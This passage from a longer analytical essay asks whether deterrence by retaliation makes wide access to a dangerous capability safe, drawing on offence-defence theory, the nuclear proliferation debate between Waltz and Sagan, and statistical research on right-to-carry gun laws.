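Once war is unavoidable, a further increase in the attacker's advantage can leave states better off, because extra arms make less difference to who wins. In their formula, the attacker's chance of winning is mA / (mA + D), where A and D are the attacker's and defender's arms and m is the attacker's advantage. When m is 1, an attacker who moves from matching the defender's arms to having twice as many raises the chance of winning from 50 to 67 per cent. When m is 9, the same increase raises it only from 90 to 95 per cent, so states have less reason to spend heavily on arms. Wars also tend to end sooner when attackers usually win. As the attacker's advantage grows, welfare therefore falls and then rises. It is lowest in the middle, where states spend heavily on arms and wars are long.

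Much of the recovery comes from the winner eliminating the loser and never needing arms again. This is a saving in the model, but people who favour wide access in order to prevent domination would consider it the worst outcome. Millions of players would also fight many wars before only one was left. Bressler and colleagues ask for caution and say that states do best when defence has a large advantage. They also identify an exception that matters for very destructive capabilities. If war does so much damage that even certain victory is worse than peace, neither state should attack, whatever the balance between offence and defence.

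### Whether anyone can measure the balance

All of this helps in judging a capability only if somebody can tell whether it favours attack or defence. Van Evera proposes measuring the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources, or the extra resources the aggressor would need. But nobody can observe either number in advance, and his balance combines technology with geography, military doctrine, social structure and alliances. He also admits that conquest is almost never easier than defence, and uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. If researchers infer the balance from how often states attack, the claim that easy conquest causes war becomes circular.

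The balance between offence and defence can also differ from one opponent to another at the same time. Bressler and colleagues point out that Napoleon's armies could feed themselves from the rich farmland of central Europe and move fast, but needed long supply columns in Russia. Leaders have often misjudged the balance. Before 1914, as Jervis describes, most of them expected a quick war because Bismarck's wars had been quick, and this belief pushed both sides to strike early. Trench warfare later showed how strong the defence was. In Van Evera's case studies, leaders' beliefs about the balance affected the risk of war more than the balance itself did. So a widely available capability that favours defence could still lead people to attack pre-emptively if enough of them believe it favours offence.

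### From two players to billions

The number of pairs among n players is n(n − 1)/2. Two players form one pair, nine form 36, and eight billion form about 3 × 10¹⁹. If each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war in a given year, the chance of at least one war among nine players is about 3.5 per cent. Among eight billion, even a one-in-a-trillion chance per pair would produce about 32 million fights a year. Most pairs of people will never meet or have anything to quarrel about, so the count of pairs greatly exaggerates the danger, though less so when a capability works at any distance.

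Many of those fights could start by mistake. Schelling describes a warning system that can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. For a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. Even two sides that calculate their moves can make each other more afraid. If one responds to danger by becoming quicker to fire, its false alarms make the other less safe, and the other becomes quicker to fire as well.

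Two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building would both be safer if they agreed to be slower to shoot. But neither can easily check how ready the other is to shoot, and a burglar might also be in the building. Each additional stranger who might be dangerous makes the agreement harder to keep.

When there are more than two players, one can also attack and let another take the blame. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on a third party that deliberately provokes a war between two others. According to Baliga and colleagues, American authorities found that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In their model, players are most likely to imitate those who already attack often, because the victim will readily blame them.

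One aggressive player makes the others bolder, even if nobody tries to frame anyone else. Suppose a clue found after an attack is four times as likely if B did it as if A did. If A and B attack equally often, there is an 80 per cent chance that B is guilty, and a victim who requires 60 per cent confidence will punish B. If A starts attacking five times as often, the same clue leaves only a 44 per cent chance that B is guilty, so the victim won't punish B, and B has less reason to hold back. As Wolitzky told MIT News, "Imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral." Baliga and colleagues found that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but that detecting more attacks can weaken it when the attackers are hard to identify.

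Their model assumes that a victim who knew the culprit would want to retaliate, which is often doubtful in a large group. Suppose a thief threatens 1,000 neighbours. Each would gain $50 if someone punished him, and punishing him would cost that person $2,000 in time and risk. The neighbourhood would gain $50,000, but whoever acted would lose $1,950, so each neighbour has a reason to free ride by leaving it to someone else. With only two players, the victim keeps the whole benefit of a tougher reputation and has more reason to retaliate.

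Societies reduce free riding by taxing everyone to pay for police and courts. But then people behave mainly because they fear the police, as Hobbes recommended, so it matters less whether their neighbours have the same weapon.

### Conditions for relying on retaliation

Fear of retaliation is a sound basis for giving everyone access to a capability only when the following conditions hold.

1. **An identifiable attacker.** Investigators find the right person often enough that attacking adds more to the expected penalty than it gains, and they seldom punish the innocent.
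2. **Something to lose.** Nearly everyone able to attack has a life, freedom, property or reputation that they value more than the attack, and that others can threaten.
3. **Survivable retaliation.** A successful attack leaves the victim, or someone acting for the victim, able to hit back.
4. **Someone willing to punish.** Whoever can retaliate has a reason to bear the cost, or society pays somebody to do it.
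5. **Few accidents.** Mistakes and false alarms are rare across the whole population of users.
6. **Time to respond.** The harm from one attack is limited or slow enough that people can stop the attacker, repair the damage and punish the attack before it decides the outcome.

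## Nuclear weapons: has peace held as more states got them?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States, then the only owner, bombed two Japanese cities. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out war with each other. This is the best evidence that people who could destroy one another will hold back. Political scientists still disagree about how much the weapons contributed to this peace, and about whether the world would be safer if more states had them.

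### Waltz's case for slow spread

Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that a few more nuclear states would probably reduce the danger. Most people at the time thought that each new one added to it.

He started from the fact that states have no police force above them, so each must protect itself. The chance of war then depends on how easily a state can feel safe without attacking anyone. Before 1914, Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, and thought its only defence was to beat France before Russia could mobilise. A state that can destroy an attacker's cities doesn't need to win battles or hold extra territory to be safe, which removes a common reason for starting wars.

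Waltz thought uncertainty causes conventional wars but prevents nuclear ones. Governments fight conventional wars when they think they will probably win and expect to survive if they lose. A government that might lose several cities would attack only if it were sure of success, which it can't be. Waltz gave the same answer to the standard objection that a country has nothing to gain by retaliating once deterrence has failed. An attacker that relied on its victim reasoning this way would be risking its own cities.

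A small arsenal is therefore enough. A poor country could hide ten real warheads among ten dummies, and an enemy would have to find and destroy all the real ones. In 1962 the American air force promised it could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it wouldn't promise 100 per cent. Waltz concluded that states that can already retaliate gain almost nothing from more warheads, so they don't need an arms race. Higgins et al. found some support for this in *Survivability Not Superiority*. States able to retaliate after a first strike tended to win nuclear crises, while having more warheads than the opponent made no clear difference. They warned that such crises are too rare for firm conclusions.

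Critics worried that reckless rulers would get the bomb. Waltz replied that deterrence only requires rulers to care about what they could lose, and that they do because they want a country left to rule. Idi Amin of Uganda, for example, quickly stopped taunting Britain when it looked as if British troops might come. Waltz also thought that highly unstable governments were unlikely to start a nuclear programme, which takes years of work by scientists and administrators, though he accepted that one begun in calmer times might succeed despite later turmoil. He believed that even Hitler would almost surely have been deterred in the 1930s by a threat of immediate mass destruction, and that if not, his generals might have disobeyed him.

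He imagined a world with ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear powers, and did not defend possession by every state. He concluded that gradual spread was better than either no spread or rapid spread. New owners need time to learn what the weapons can and can't do for them. He wanted the United States to try less hard to prevent the spread, but not to promote it.

Two other parts of his argument make it hard to extend to billions of people. First, he attributed the long peace only partly to nuclear weapons. He also credited the existence of just two superpowers, each of which knew exactly whom to watch, and he expected this to last because new nuclear states would remain much weaker. Second, he accepted that a small state might one day use its weapons, but thought the damage would stay regional and "the world will not end". That reassurance would not apply to a capability that let any owner cause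 a global disaster.

### Sagan's reply

Waltz asked what a sensible state would do. The political scientist Scott Sagan objected, in *More Will Be Worse*, that the large organisations that look after nuclear weapons follow routines, protect their own interests and often lose sight of what the weapons are for.

Waltz and Sagan agreed that deterrence is stable only if nobody attacks a rival that is still building its first bomb, each side's weapons can survive a first strike, and nobody fires a weapon by accident or without permission. Waltz expected states to meet these requirements because they have every incentive to. Sagan thought that armed forces often wouldn't, unless civilians controlled them closely.

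Sagan gave several reasons why officers favour preventive war, which means attacking a rival before it grows stronger, more than civilians do. Officers tend to expect that war will come eventually, so they see an advantage in fighting while their side is ahead. Their training teaches them to seize the initiative and defeat the enemy, and they regard the political aftermath as someone else's responsibility.

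The superpowers' early history offers some evidence for both sides. Waltz himself reported that the Americans and the Soviets both considered striking China's young nuclear programme, and that President Truman's navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech that seemed to favour preventive war. So people in power did propose preventive attacks, although Matthews was a civilian. But neither government carried one out.

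Sagan expected newer nuclear states to have more trouble. In many of them, the army runs the government, or the government fears a coup and promotes officers for loyalty instead of competence. Officers busy with domestic politics are less likely to hide the weapons well or prevent accidents. Waltz had answered that even a backward country would need expert technicians to have a bomb, and would have every reason to take care of it.

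Sagan has also warned that weak controls could let terrorists steal a weapon. Terrorists with no territory are much harder to deter than a government, and Waltz's argument about rulers who want a country to rule doesn't apply to them. Terrorists have already shown interest in nuclear weapons. In August 2001, Osama bin Laden discussed them with a retired Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, at a meeting in Afghanistan.

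### Two close calls

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and its navy surrounded the island. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Crew members later recalled that the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow and thought war might have started, wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing. Another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward, 2017) notes that the Soviets probably already had short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba to use against an invasion, which Kennedy's top military advisers were urging.

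On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters and other command centres showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off and bomber crews got ready. Officers then directly checked the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

Waltz's supporters can point out that people checked before acting in 1979, and that Kennedy and Khrushchev compromised because both were frightened. The officers in 1979 could take the time to check partly because American submarines would have survived even a real attack. But these events involved the two states with the most money and experience, and the outcome in the submarine depended on a few tired men whom neither leader could reach. Sagan compared the Cold War to walking across thin ice, and saw no reason to assume that other states could cross safely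 because two had done it once.

### What the statistics found

Researchers have also tried to measure the effect of nuclear weapons by comparing many states and many years.

Asal and Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, compared the violence of international crises with the number of nuclear-armed states involved, allowing for other differences such as non-nuclear strength. Crises involving a nuclear state were more likely to end without violence, and war became even less likely as the number of nuclear states rose. Asal and Beardsley cautioned that this doesn't mean adding a nuclear state to a crisis would prevent a war. Their study also covers only crises that had already begun, so it doesn't show whether nuclear weapons cause more of them. Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined that question for 1945 to 2000 in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* and found that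 nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises happened.

Also in 2009, Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo tried to correct for the fact that states with dangerous enemies are more likely to build a bomb. After this correction, nuclear weapons made little difference to how often a state got into military disputes, though they seemed to bring it more diplomatic influence.

The most dramatic result comes from *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009), which compared pairs of states year by year. It estimated that war was about 2.7 million times less likely when both states had nuclear weapons than when neither did, but more likely when only one did.

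*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) showed that this figure was meaningless because Rauchhaus's data contained no wars between nuclear states. When an event never happens in one group, making the estimated effect larger always improves a standard statistical model's fit slightly, so there is no best estimate and the software may report an enormous number. Bell and Miller corrected for this with a method that, in the simplest case, amounts to adding half a war and half a peaceful year to each group before comparing them.

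They also reconsidered the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan. Researchers usually require 1,000 battle deaths before they call a conflict a war, and Steward notes that a difference of about a hundred deaths decided whether Kargil qualified. He reports Bell and Miller's results with Kargil counted as a war and with it excluded. The ratio below is the likelihood of war between two non-nuclear states divided by the likelihood of war between two nuclear states.

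| Treatment of Kargil | Estimated ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Not a war | 1.6 | 0.09 to 30 |
| A war | 0.47 | 0.08 to 3.0 |

Nuclear pairs look somewhat more peaceful than other pairs if Kargil isn't counted as a war, and about twice as warlike if it is. Both intervals include 1 (no difference), so the corrected data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit, or some harm.

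Bell and Miller also found that nuclear pairs were no more likely than others to have small clashes, once they accounted for how often the two states had clashed before getting the bomb. When only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, small clashes were more common but wars were not. They thought this was because new nuclear states expand their interests and quarrel with countries they had previously left alone. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed their data and found that this result depended heavily on treating very different pairs of states as comparable. A more careful comparison instead found that other states were less likely to start military disputes with a nuclear-armed state, and this result was more robust.

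### Why the question is still open

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, counted 44 pairs of states in which both had nuclear weapons at some point between 1954 and 2010. These pairs provide 1,115 years of data, against more than 500,000 for non-nuclear pairs. Twenty-five of the 44 had no military conflict, but many of those, such as Britain and France, would have been at peace anyway. The non-nuclear pairs also include many, such as Tanzania and Turkey, that have no reason to fight.

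Suppose an ordinary pair of states goes to war once in 5,000 years. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be an 80 per cent chance of seeing no war in 1,115 years of data. Serious rivals would fight more often, so their peace is stronger evidence of an effect, but there are only a handful of them. Bell and Miller mention other possible reasons for their peace, including the heavy losses a conventional war between great powers would bring and the distance between many of them.

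We have even less evidence about how often deterrence will fail. Steward counts three crises in which nuclear war was a credible possibility, in Cuba in 1962, the Middle East in 1973 and Kargil in 1999. If each had had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance of getting through all three would still have been about 73 per cent. He concludes that we can't tell from the evidence whether to expect a nuclear war once in 100 years or once in 10,000. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear state, the chance of having had no nuclear war by now would be about 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 93 per cent. So the long peace is only about twice as likely under the lower risk, although the higher risk makes a nuclear war more likely than not over a century.

 

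Fear of nuclear war has probably made leaders more careful. But Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, points out that a theory can be right more often than its rival and still be a bad guide to policy. If Waltz's predictions came true nineteen times out of twenty and the exception was a nuclear exchange, governments might reasonably decide not to rely on them.

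### Small wars between nuclear states

Glenn Snyder's stability-instability paradox predicts that states too frightened to fight an all-out war will feel freer to fight small ones. The main test case is the Kargil war. In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops secretly occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India spent about two months driving them out, and the fighting killed more than a thousand people. Pakistan withdrew its remaining forces under American pressure.

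India attacked with artillery and aircraft but kept its forces on its own side of the line. In 1965, before either country had the bomb, India had answered a similar infiltration by invading Pakistan towards Lahore. The comparison suggests that nuclear weapons restrained India, but Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence can't establish why India held back. They describe how one scholar, citing India's army chief, attributed the restraint to concern for world opinion, while another argued that it must have been fear of Pakistan's arsenal.

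A model by the political scientist Robert Powell gives a different reason for small wars. In the model, a state that uses more force is more likely to win a limited fight but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. India has the stronger army but can't use all of it without running that risk, so Pakistan can start small fights that it would otherwise expect to lose. Snyder argues that small wars happen because both sides think escalation is unlikely, whereas in Powell's model they happen because escalation is likely enough to hold back the stronger side. The weaker side therefore has a reason to keep the situation dangerous.

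To test the paradox, Bailo and Goldsmith estimated how much conflict there would have been without nuclear weapons between India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each pair, they combined other pairs of states into a weighted average that resembled it before it went nuclear, then compared how much conflict each had afterwards. Only one of the three pairs had the increase in conflict that the paradox predicts.

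Those figures may miss some of the violence, because states can also fight through proxies. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflict to the data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. Proxy violence is also harder to attribute, since a government can deny that it controls the people it arms.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought over Kashmir again in 2025. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries then fought with aircraft, drones, missiles and artillery. India struck several Pakistani air bases before they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

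Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, writes in the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) that nuclear deterrence has undoubtedly helped to prevent a full-scale war between India and Pakistan since 1998. The two countries have still had military crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and India's responses have become more forceful. In 2016 it sent soldiers a short way across the Line of Control in Kashmir, in 2019 it bombed a target in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it hit air bases. Each crisis that ends safely may persuade both governments that they can go a little further next time, which could make a full-scale war more likely.

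### Attacks on states without a bomb

Waltz thought preventive strikes were unlikely to achieve much. A state could safely attack a nuclear programme in its early years, but the victim could rebuild, so the attacker would have to keep striking or occupy the country. Later, the attacker couldn't be sure the victim had no bomb yet. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, and Waltz thought this had made Arab states more determined to get nuclear weapons.

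In a more recent case, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists and military commanders on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel but had no threat severe enough to deter the attack. Sagan was therefore right to worry about the period before a state has the bomb, although civilian leaders ordered these strikes. Waltz's doubts about what such strikes achieve also look reasonable, because Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade, before the war, and international inspectors couldn't verify where it was afterwards.

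Iran fits a wider pattern. Beardsley and Asal found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises, and Sobek, Foster and Robison concluded in *Conventional Wisdom?* (2012) that pursuing the bomb often involves violence, even though having it brings many benefits. A threatened government could easily conclude that it should finish its bomb quickly and in secret. North Korea's safety since it got the bomb isn't clear evidence of what the bomb adds, because its artillery could already hit Seoul.

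### From nine states to billions of people

Nuclear deterrence has worked, as far as we can tell, between governments that have territory and populations in known locations. Radar and satellites can usually trace a missile to its launch site. A submarine at sea can retaliate even after its country has lost every city, while a private person who is attacked first usually has no comparable way to strike back. The nuclear powers therefore come close to meeting several of the conditions for deterring attacks by retaliation, but mostly for reasons that don't apply to individuals.

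Waltz's reassurances about bad rulers depend on a bomb being hard to get and on a ruler needing other people to use it. Building one takes money, experts and years of work, which he thought would keep the least stable governments from starting. A ruler also needs generals and technicians to carry out orders, and they can refuse. A capability that anyone can use alone removes both obstacles, so one person could start a war.

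The number of owners also affects the risk of accidents. If each of the nine nuclear states had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of launching a weapon by mistake, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 0.1 per cent a year. A million owners who were just as careful would have about a hundred accidents a year.

The peace has also held while access to nuclear weapons was heavily restricted. Governments guard nuclear material, inspect one another's facilities and put pressure on states that seem to want a bomb. Waltz cited an estimate that more than forty countries could have built a bomb by 1980, but he counted only six or seven that had. He thought the gap was mostly due to countries' own hesitation, not American policy. Under either explanation, there has never been a time when every country able to build a bomb had one.

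Finally, the spread was slow and fairly visible. North Korea held its first nuclear test in 2006, 61 years after the first test by any country, and rivals had time to set up hotlines, learn from their close calls and negotiate limits on their arsenals. Waltz considered that time essential even for a dozen or so governments. A company that publishes software can give millions of people a new capability in a day, before any of them has had a crisis to learn from.

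## Firearms: do armed citizens deter crime?

Firearms offer a more direct test than nuclear weapons of whether ordinary people deter one another. According to the Manhattan Institute, only five American states had a right to carry concealed weapons at the start of the 1980s. Most states have since passed right-to-carry laws, which require the authorities to license almost any adult who may legally own a gun. Susan Parker, in *Guns in Public*, counts 29 states that have adopted permitless carry since 2013, which removes the licence requirement and the background check that came with it.

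Supporters of right-to-carry laws expect them to deter criminals. Robbers can't see who has a concealed gun, so when some people carry one, every stranger looks riskier to rob, including those who are unarmed. Lojack, a concealed transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars, seems to have deterred car thieves in this way. A 1998 study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that car theft fell in the cities where Lojack went on sale. *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2022) cites that result and adds that if concealed guns work the same way, robbery should fall the most, because it is the violent crime most often committed outside the home.

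### Lott and Mustard's result

The economists John Lott and David Mustard produced the first influential evidence that armed citizens deter crime. In *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* (1997), they used data for American counties from 1977 to 1992. They estimated that if the states without right-to-carry laws had passed them in 1992, there would have been about 1,500 fewer murders, 4,000 fewer rapes, 11,000 fewer robberies and 60,000 fewer aggravated assaults a year. They found no rise in accidental deaths, though some criminals seemed to switch to property crimes that rely on stealth. In a shorter article, Lott (1997) put the most cautious estimates at an 8 per cent fall in murder and a 5 per cent fall in rape.

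Studies like this compare how crime changed in places that passed a law with how it changed in places that didn't. Suppose two states each start with 500 violent crimes per 100,000 people, and only the first passes the law. Four years later the first has 550 and the second has 650, so the law appears to have prevented 100 crimes per 100,000 people. But if the second state had a crack cocaine epidemic that the first escaped, its crime rate would have risen more anyway. Suppose the researchers then add data from after the epidemic, when the second state has fallen to 450 and the first is back at 500. By the same method, the law now appears to have caused 50 extra crimes per 100,000 people.

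The method is sound only if crime in both places would have followed the same trend without the law. Nobody can observe that, so researchers adjust for poverty, age, policing and other factors, and their choices affect the result. In the 1990s they had few states and few years of data, and crack had raised crime much more in some places than in others. *Shooting Down the More Guns, Less Crime Hypothesis* (Ayres and Donohue, 2002) found that some plausible-looking models reproduced Lott and Mustard's result, but more refined ones did not.

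In 2004 a National Research Council panel concluded that the evidence couldn't show whether right-to-carry laws raised or lowered crime, because small changes to the model or the years covered changed the estimates so much. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented because he thought the evidence suggested that the laws reduced murder. The panel also warned that even if the laws deterred some criminals, they might lead others to arm themselves, or cause more accidents and more shootings during arguments.

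### Later studies of right-to-carry laws

By the 2010s researchers had many more states to compare and up to 40 years of data. In *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (2019), Donohue, Aneja and Weber compared each state that passed a right-to-carry law with a weighted mix of other states, or "synthetic control", the method Bailo and Goldsmith used for nuclear rivals. Ten years after the law, violent crime was 13 to 15 per cent higher than in the mix. A state that would otherwise have 400 violent crimes per 100,000 people would have 52 to 60 more.

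A state average can hide what happens in cities, where most violent crime occurs. *More Guns, More Unintended Consequences* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2022) studied 47 large cities from 1979 to 2019. After right-to-carry laws, violent crime with guns rose by 29 per cent, gun robbery by 32 per cent and the value of stolen guns by 35 per cent. The share of violent crimes that the police solved fell by 13 per cent, for example from 41 per cent to about 36 per cent. The estimates for murder were too imprecise to show whether it rose or fell.

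A year later the researchers enlarged the sample to 217 cities and found that the rise was concentrated in the 65 biggest. In those cities, violent crime rose by 20 per cent and gun theft by 50 per cent, while the share of crimes solved fell by 9 per cent. The size of the effects therefore depends a good deal on which cities are in the sample, although their direction stayed the same. Robbery also rose, the opposite of what the deterrence hypothesis predicts.

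### Permitless carry

Most of this research treats permitless carry and ordinary right-to-carry laws as one policy. Parker studied permitless carry separately in *Jumping the Gun* (2026). She compared monthly police records from 11 states that adopted it between 2015 and 2019 with records from states that did not. In the first 12 months after adoption, violent crime rose by about 7 per cent and assaults with firearms by about 12 per cent. Property crime didn't change, so she found neither general deterrence nor the switch to stealthier crimes that Lott and Mustard had reported.

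Gun assaults began to rise after the legislatures passed the laws but before the laws took effect. Parker thinks gun owners started carrying early. Gun assaults in public places rose by about 15 per cent, while assaults without guns did not rise significantly. This favours Parker's explanation over a general increase in violence, which would probably have affected both kinds of assault. Surveys also suggest that the number of Americans who carried concealed guns rose from about 9 million in 2015 to 16 million in 2019.

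Her study covers only a year, and mostly states with little gun violence and few big cities. When presenting the work, Parker (2025) listed five earlier papers that had found either a fall in murder and violent crime or no effect. Another study, *Examining the Impact of Permitless Firearm Legislation and COVID-19 on Crime*, found no significant change in murder, assault or robbery in Lexington, Oklahoma City and Tulsa. But its estimates for single cities are very uncertain. For murder in Lexington, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 66 per cent rise, so the study could easily have missed an effect of the size Parker found.

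The research organisation RAND grades the evidence on gun laws. Its *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) rated the evidence that right-to-carry laws increase violent crime as "limited", a grade that could rest on a single sound study if no equally good study contradicted it. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) rated the evidence of harm "supportive", the highest grade. The fifth and final edition of RAND's review, released in January (RAND, 2026), covers 207 studies. Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* that this edition finds supportive evidence that right-to-carry laws increase murder, murder with guns and violent crime overall. For permitless carry, she mentions only limited evidence of more fatal shootings by police. The edition includes studies only through 2024, so it doesn't cover Parker's.

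### Objections to these studies

Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell reran the synthetic-control study of 33 states and found that violent crime fell in more states than it rose in, according to the review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*. Their result is a reason not to assume that the laws have the same effect everywhere, but the average effect could still be harmful. For example, if crime fell by 2 per cent in 20 states and rose by 30 per cent in 13, the average change would be a rise of about 11 per cent. The review also notes that the original study found no robust effect on murder.

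The Peace Officers Research Association of California (2025) made the fullest recent case for the other side in a November 2025 Supreme Court brief, filed with a highway patrol association and Lott's own Crime Prevention Research Center. The brief supported a challenge to Hawaii's rule that people need the owner's permission to carry a gun on private property open to the public. By the groups' count, 52 academic studies have examined right-to-carry laws since 1997. Twenty-five found that violent crime fell and only 12 found that it rose, all of those after 2010.

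Donohue's side thinks that later studies differ because they have more data. The brief attributes the difference to a mistake in the comparison. When a state passes its law late, some statistical methods compare it with states that already have one. If crime is still falling in those earlier states because of their laws, the late state will seem to do badly even if its law did no harm. This is a real flaw, and economists have developed methods that avoid it by comparing states that pass a law only with states without one. The brief applies two of these methods, named here after the economists who devised them.

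| Crime | Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | −5.9%* | −6.5% |
| Rape | −1.1% | −9.9%* |
| Robbery | −4.4% | +1.9% |
| Assault | −0.9% | +1.1% |

*Statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 per cent level.

Only two of the eight estimates are clearly different from zero, and the two methods give different results for which crime fell. The brief combines the estimates into a reduction of about 6 per cent in the total cost to victims, but it values a murder at $5.6 million, so murder makes up 96 per cent of the total. It finds essentially no change in robbery and assault, which are far more common. The brief's own figures therefore offer little support for the idea that robbers are deterred when more people carry guns.

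The city researchers also used de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method as a check, and still concluded that crime rises. The mistake in the comparison therefore can't fully explain why the two sides disagree. The two sides also study different places and years, and make different adjustments. Another objection in the brief is that synthetic controls can't account for later changes in policing or imprisonment, but the city researchers adjust for both.

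Another objection is that states that adopted late charged higher fees and required more training, so fewer people got permits and any deterrent effect was smaller. In 2005, the states that had adopted in the 2000s required an average of 9.5 hours of training, compared with less than one hour in the earliest group. Donohue, Benavides and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Bruen* that changes in fees and training affected neither the number of permits nor crime. This is weak evidence, because they had only four changes in training hours to study, all reductions. The brief's own permit figures are stronger evidence against the objection. From 2007 to 2019, the share of adults with permits grew by 4.8 percentage points in the late states and 5.8 points in the others, a difference that seems too small to turn a large fall in crime into a rise.

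The brief also compares Illinois, where a permit costs over $400, with Indiana, where it is free and crime is lower. A few pages earlier, it rejects this kind of comparison because states differ in too many other ways.

The evidence is stronger on how permit holders themselves behave. In the 26 states with good data, the authorities revoke fewer than 0.2 per cent of permits, and permit holders are convicted of firearms offences far less often than other people. This is good evidence that permit holders rarely become criminals, but it doesn't settle whether the laws raise crime, because thieves can steal guns from law-abiding owners.

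The brief counts 562 incidents between 2014 and 2024 in which somebody tried to kill people in a public or crowded place. Armed civilians stopped 199 of them and the police stopped 167. If those figures are right, carrying a gun saves lives in some attacks. But a civilian who shoots an attacker hasn't deterred the attack, and such attacks cause only a small part of all gun deaths. The brief also gives some evidence of deterrence. The man who attacked a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 wrote that places which ban concealed guns might be good targets, and Nashville police said the 2023 school attacker had avoided another site because of its security. These cases suggest that some killers choose undefended places, but both attackers still attacked somewhere else.

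Lott also points out that murder fell in 2025 while more Americans were carrying guns. A national trend like this is very weak evidence, because so much else changes from year to year. Murder rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020, when carrying was also increasing.

### How often people defend themselves with guns

Advocates of carrying guns often argue that police records miss most of the benefit, since a person who scares off an attacker may never report it. In his summary of the case for concealed handguns, Lott relies on a 1995 survey by the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz, and notes that most defenders only need to show the gun. Kleck and Gertz estimated that Americans used guns in self-defence up to 2.5 million times a year, while the federal government's crime survey implies around 100,000 or fewer.

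Part of the gap arises because rare events are hard to measure by survey. Suppose researchers ask 5,000 people, of whom five really used a gun in self-defence last year. If 1 per cent of the others wrongly say yes, because they misremember the date or misdescribe a quarrel, the survey will record about 55 cases, eleven times the true number. The federal survey may undercount, because it asks about self-defence only after someone has reported being the victim of a crime.

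We can't tell from the number of defensive gun uses whether guns reduce crime overall, because if more guns cause more robberies, they also cause more occasions for self-defence. Donohue, Oktay and colleagues (2024), in *Does Defensive Gun Use Deter Crime?*, found that more defensive gun use went with more violent crime and more deaths, among victims and suspects alike. They think carrying gives criminals more reason and more opportunity to get guns. But high crime also leads people to defend themselves, so the correlation alone can't establish their explanation. A defensive use may still greatly benefit the person who escaped danger.

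### How armed citizens could deter robbers and still raise crime

Donohue's city study uses a simple model to explain how crime can rise even when armed citizens deter robbers. A robber weighs the expected takings against the risks of being arrested and of the victim shooting. Suppose a robbery brings in $1,500. The police solve 26 per cent of robberies, the average in the study, and an arrest is as bad for the robber as losing $5,000. The victim has a 1 per cent chance of shooting, which is as bad as losing $10,000. The expected cost is $1,300 from arrest and $100 from the victim shooting, so the robber expects to come out $100 ahead.

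Then a right-to-carry law doubles the chance that the victim shoots, which raises the robber's expected cost of being shot to $200. But the police now solve only 22 per cent of robberies, a fall close to the one the study found, so the expected cost of arrest drops to $1,100. The robber comes out $200 ahead, twice as much as before. The dollar amounts are invented, but they show how even a modest fall in the chance of arrest can outweigh a large rise in the danger from victims, because arrest is the more likely of the two penalties.

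One possible reason the police solve fewer crimes is that they have to deal with more stolen guns, accidental shots and road-rage complaints. Officers may also avoid confronting people who might be armed. The rise in crime doesn't explain most of the fall in solution rates, which still dropped by 7 to 14 per cent after the researchers adjusted for the amount of violent crime. Under permitless carry, an officer who sees a gun also has no easy way to tell whether its owner may legally carry it. Arrests for weapons offences fell by more than 20 per cent in Parker's 11 states, partly because some conduct had become legal.

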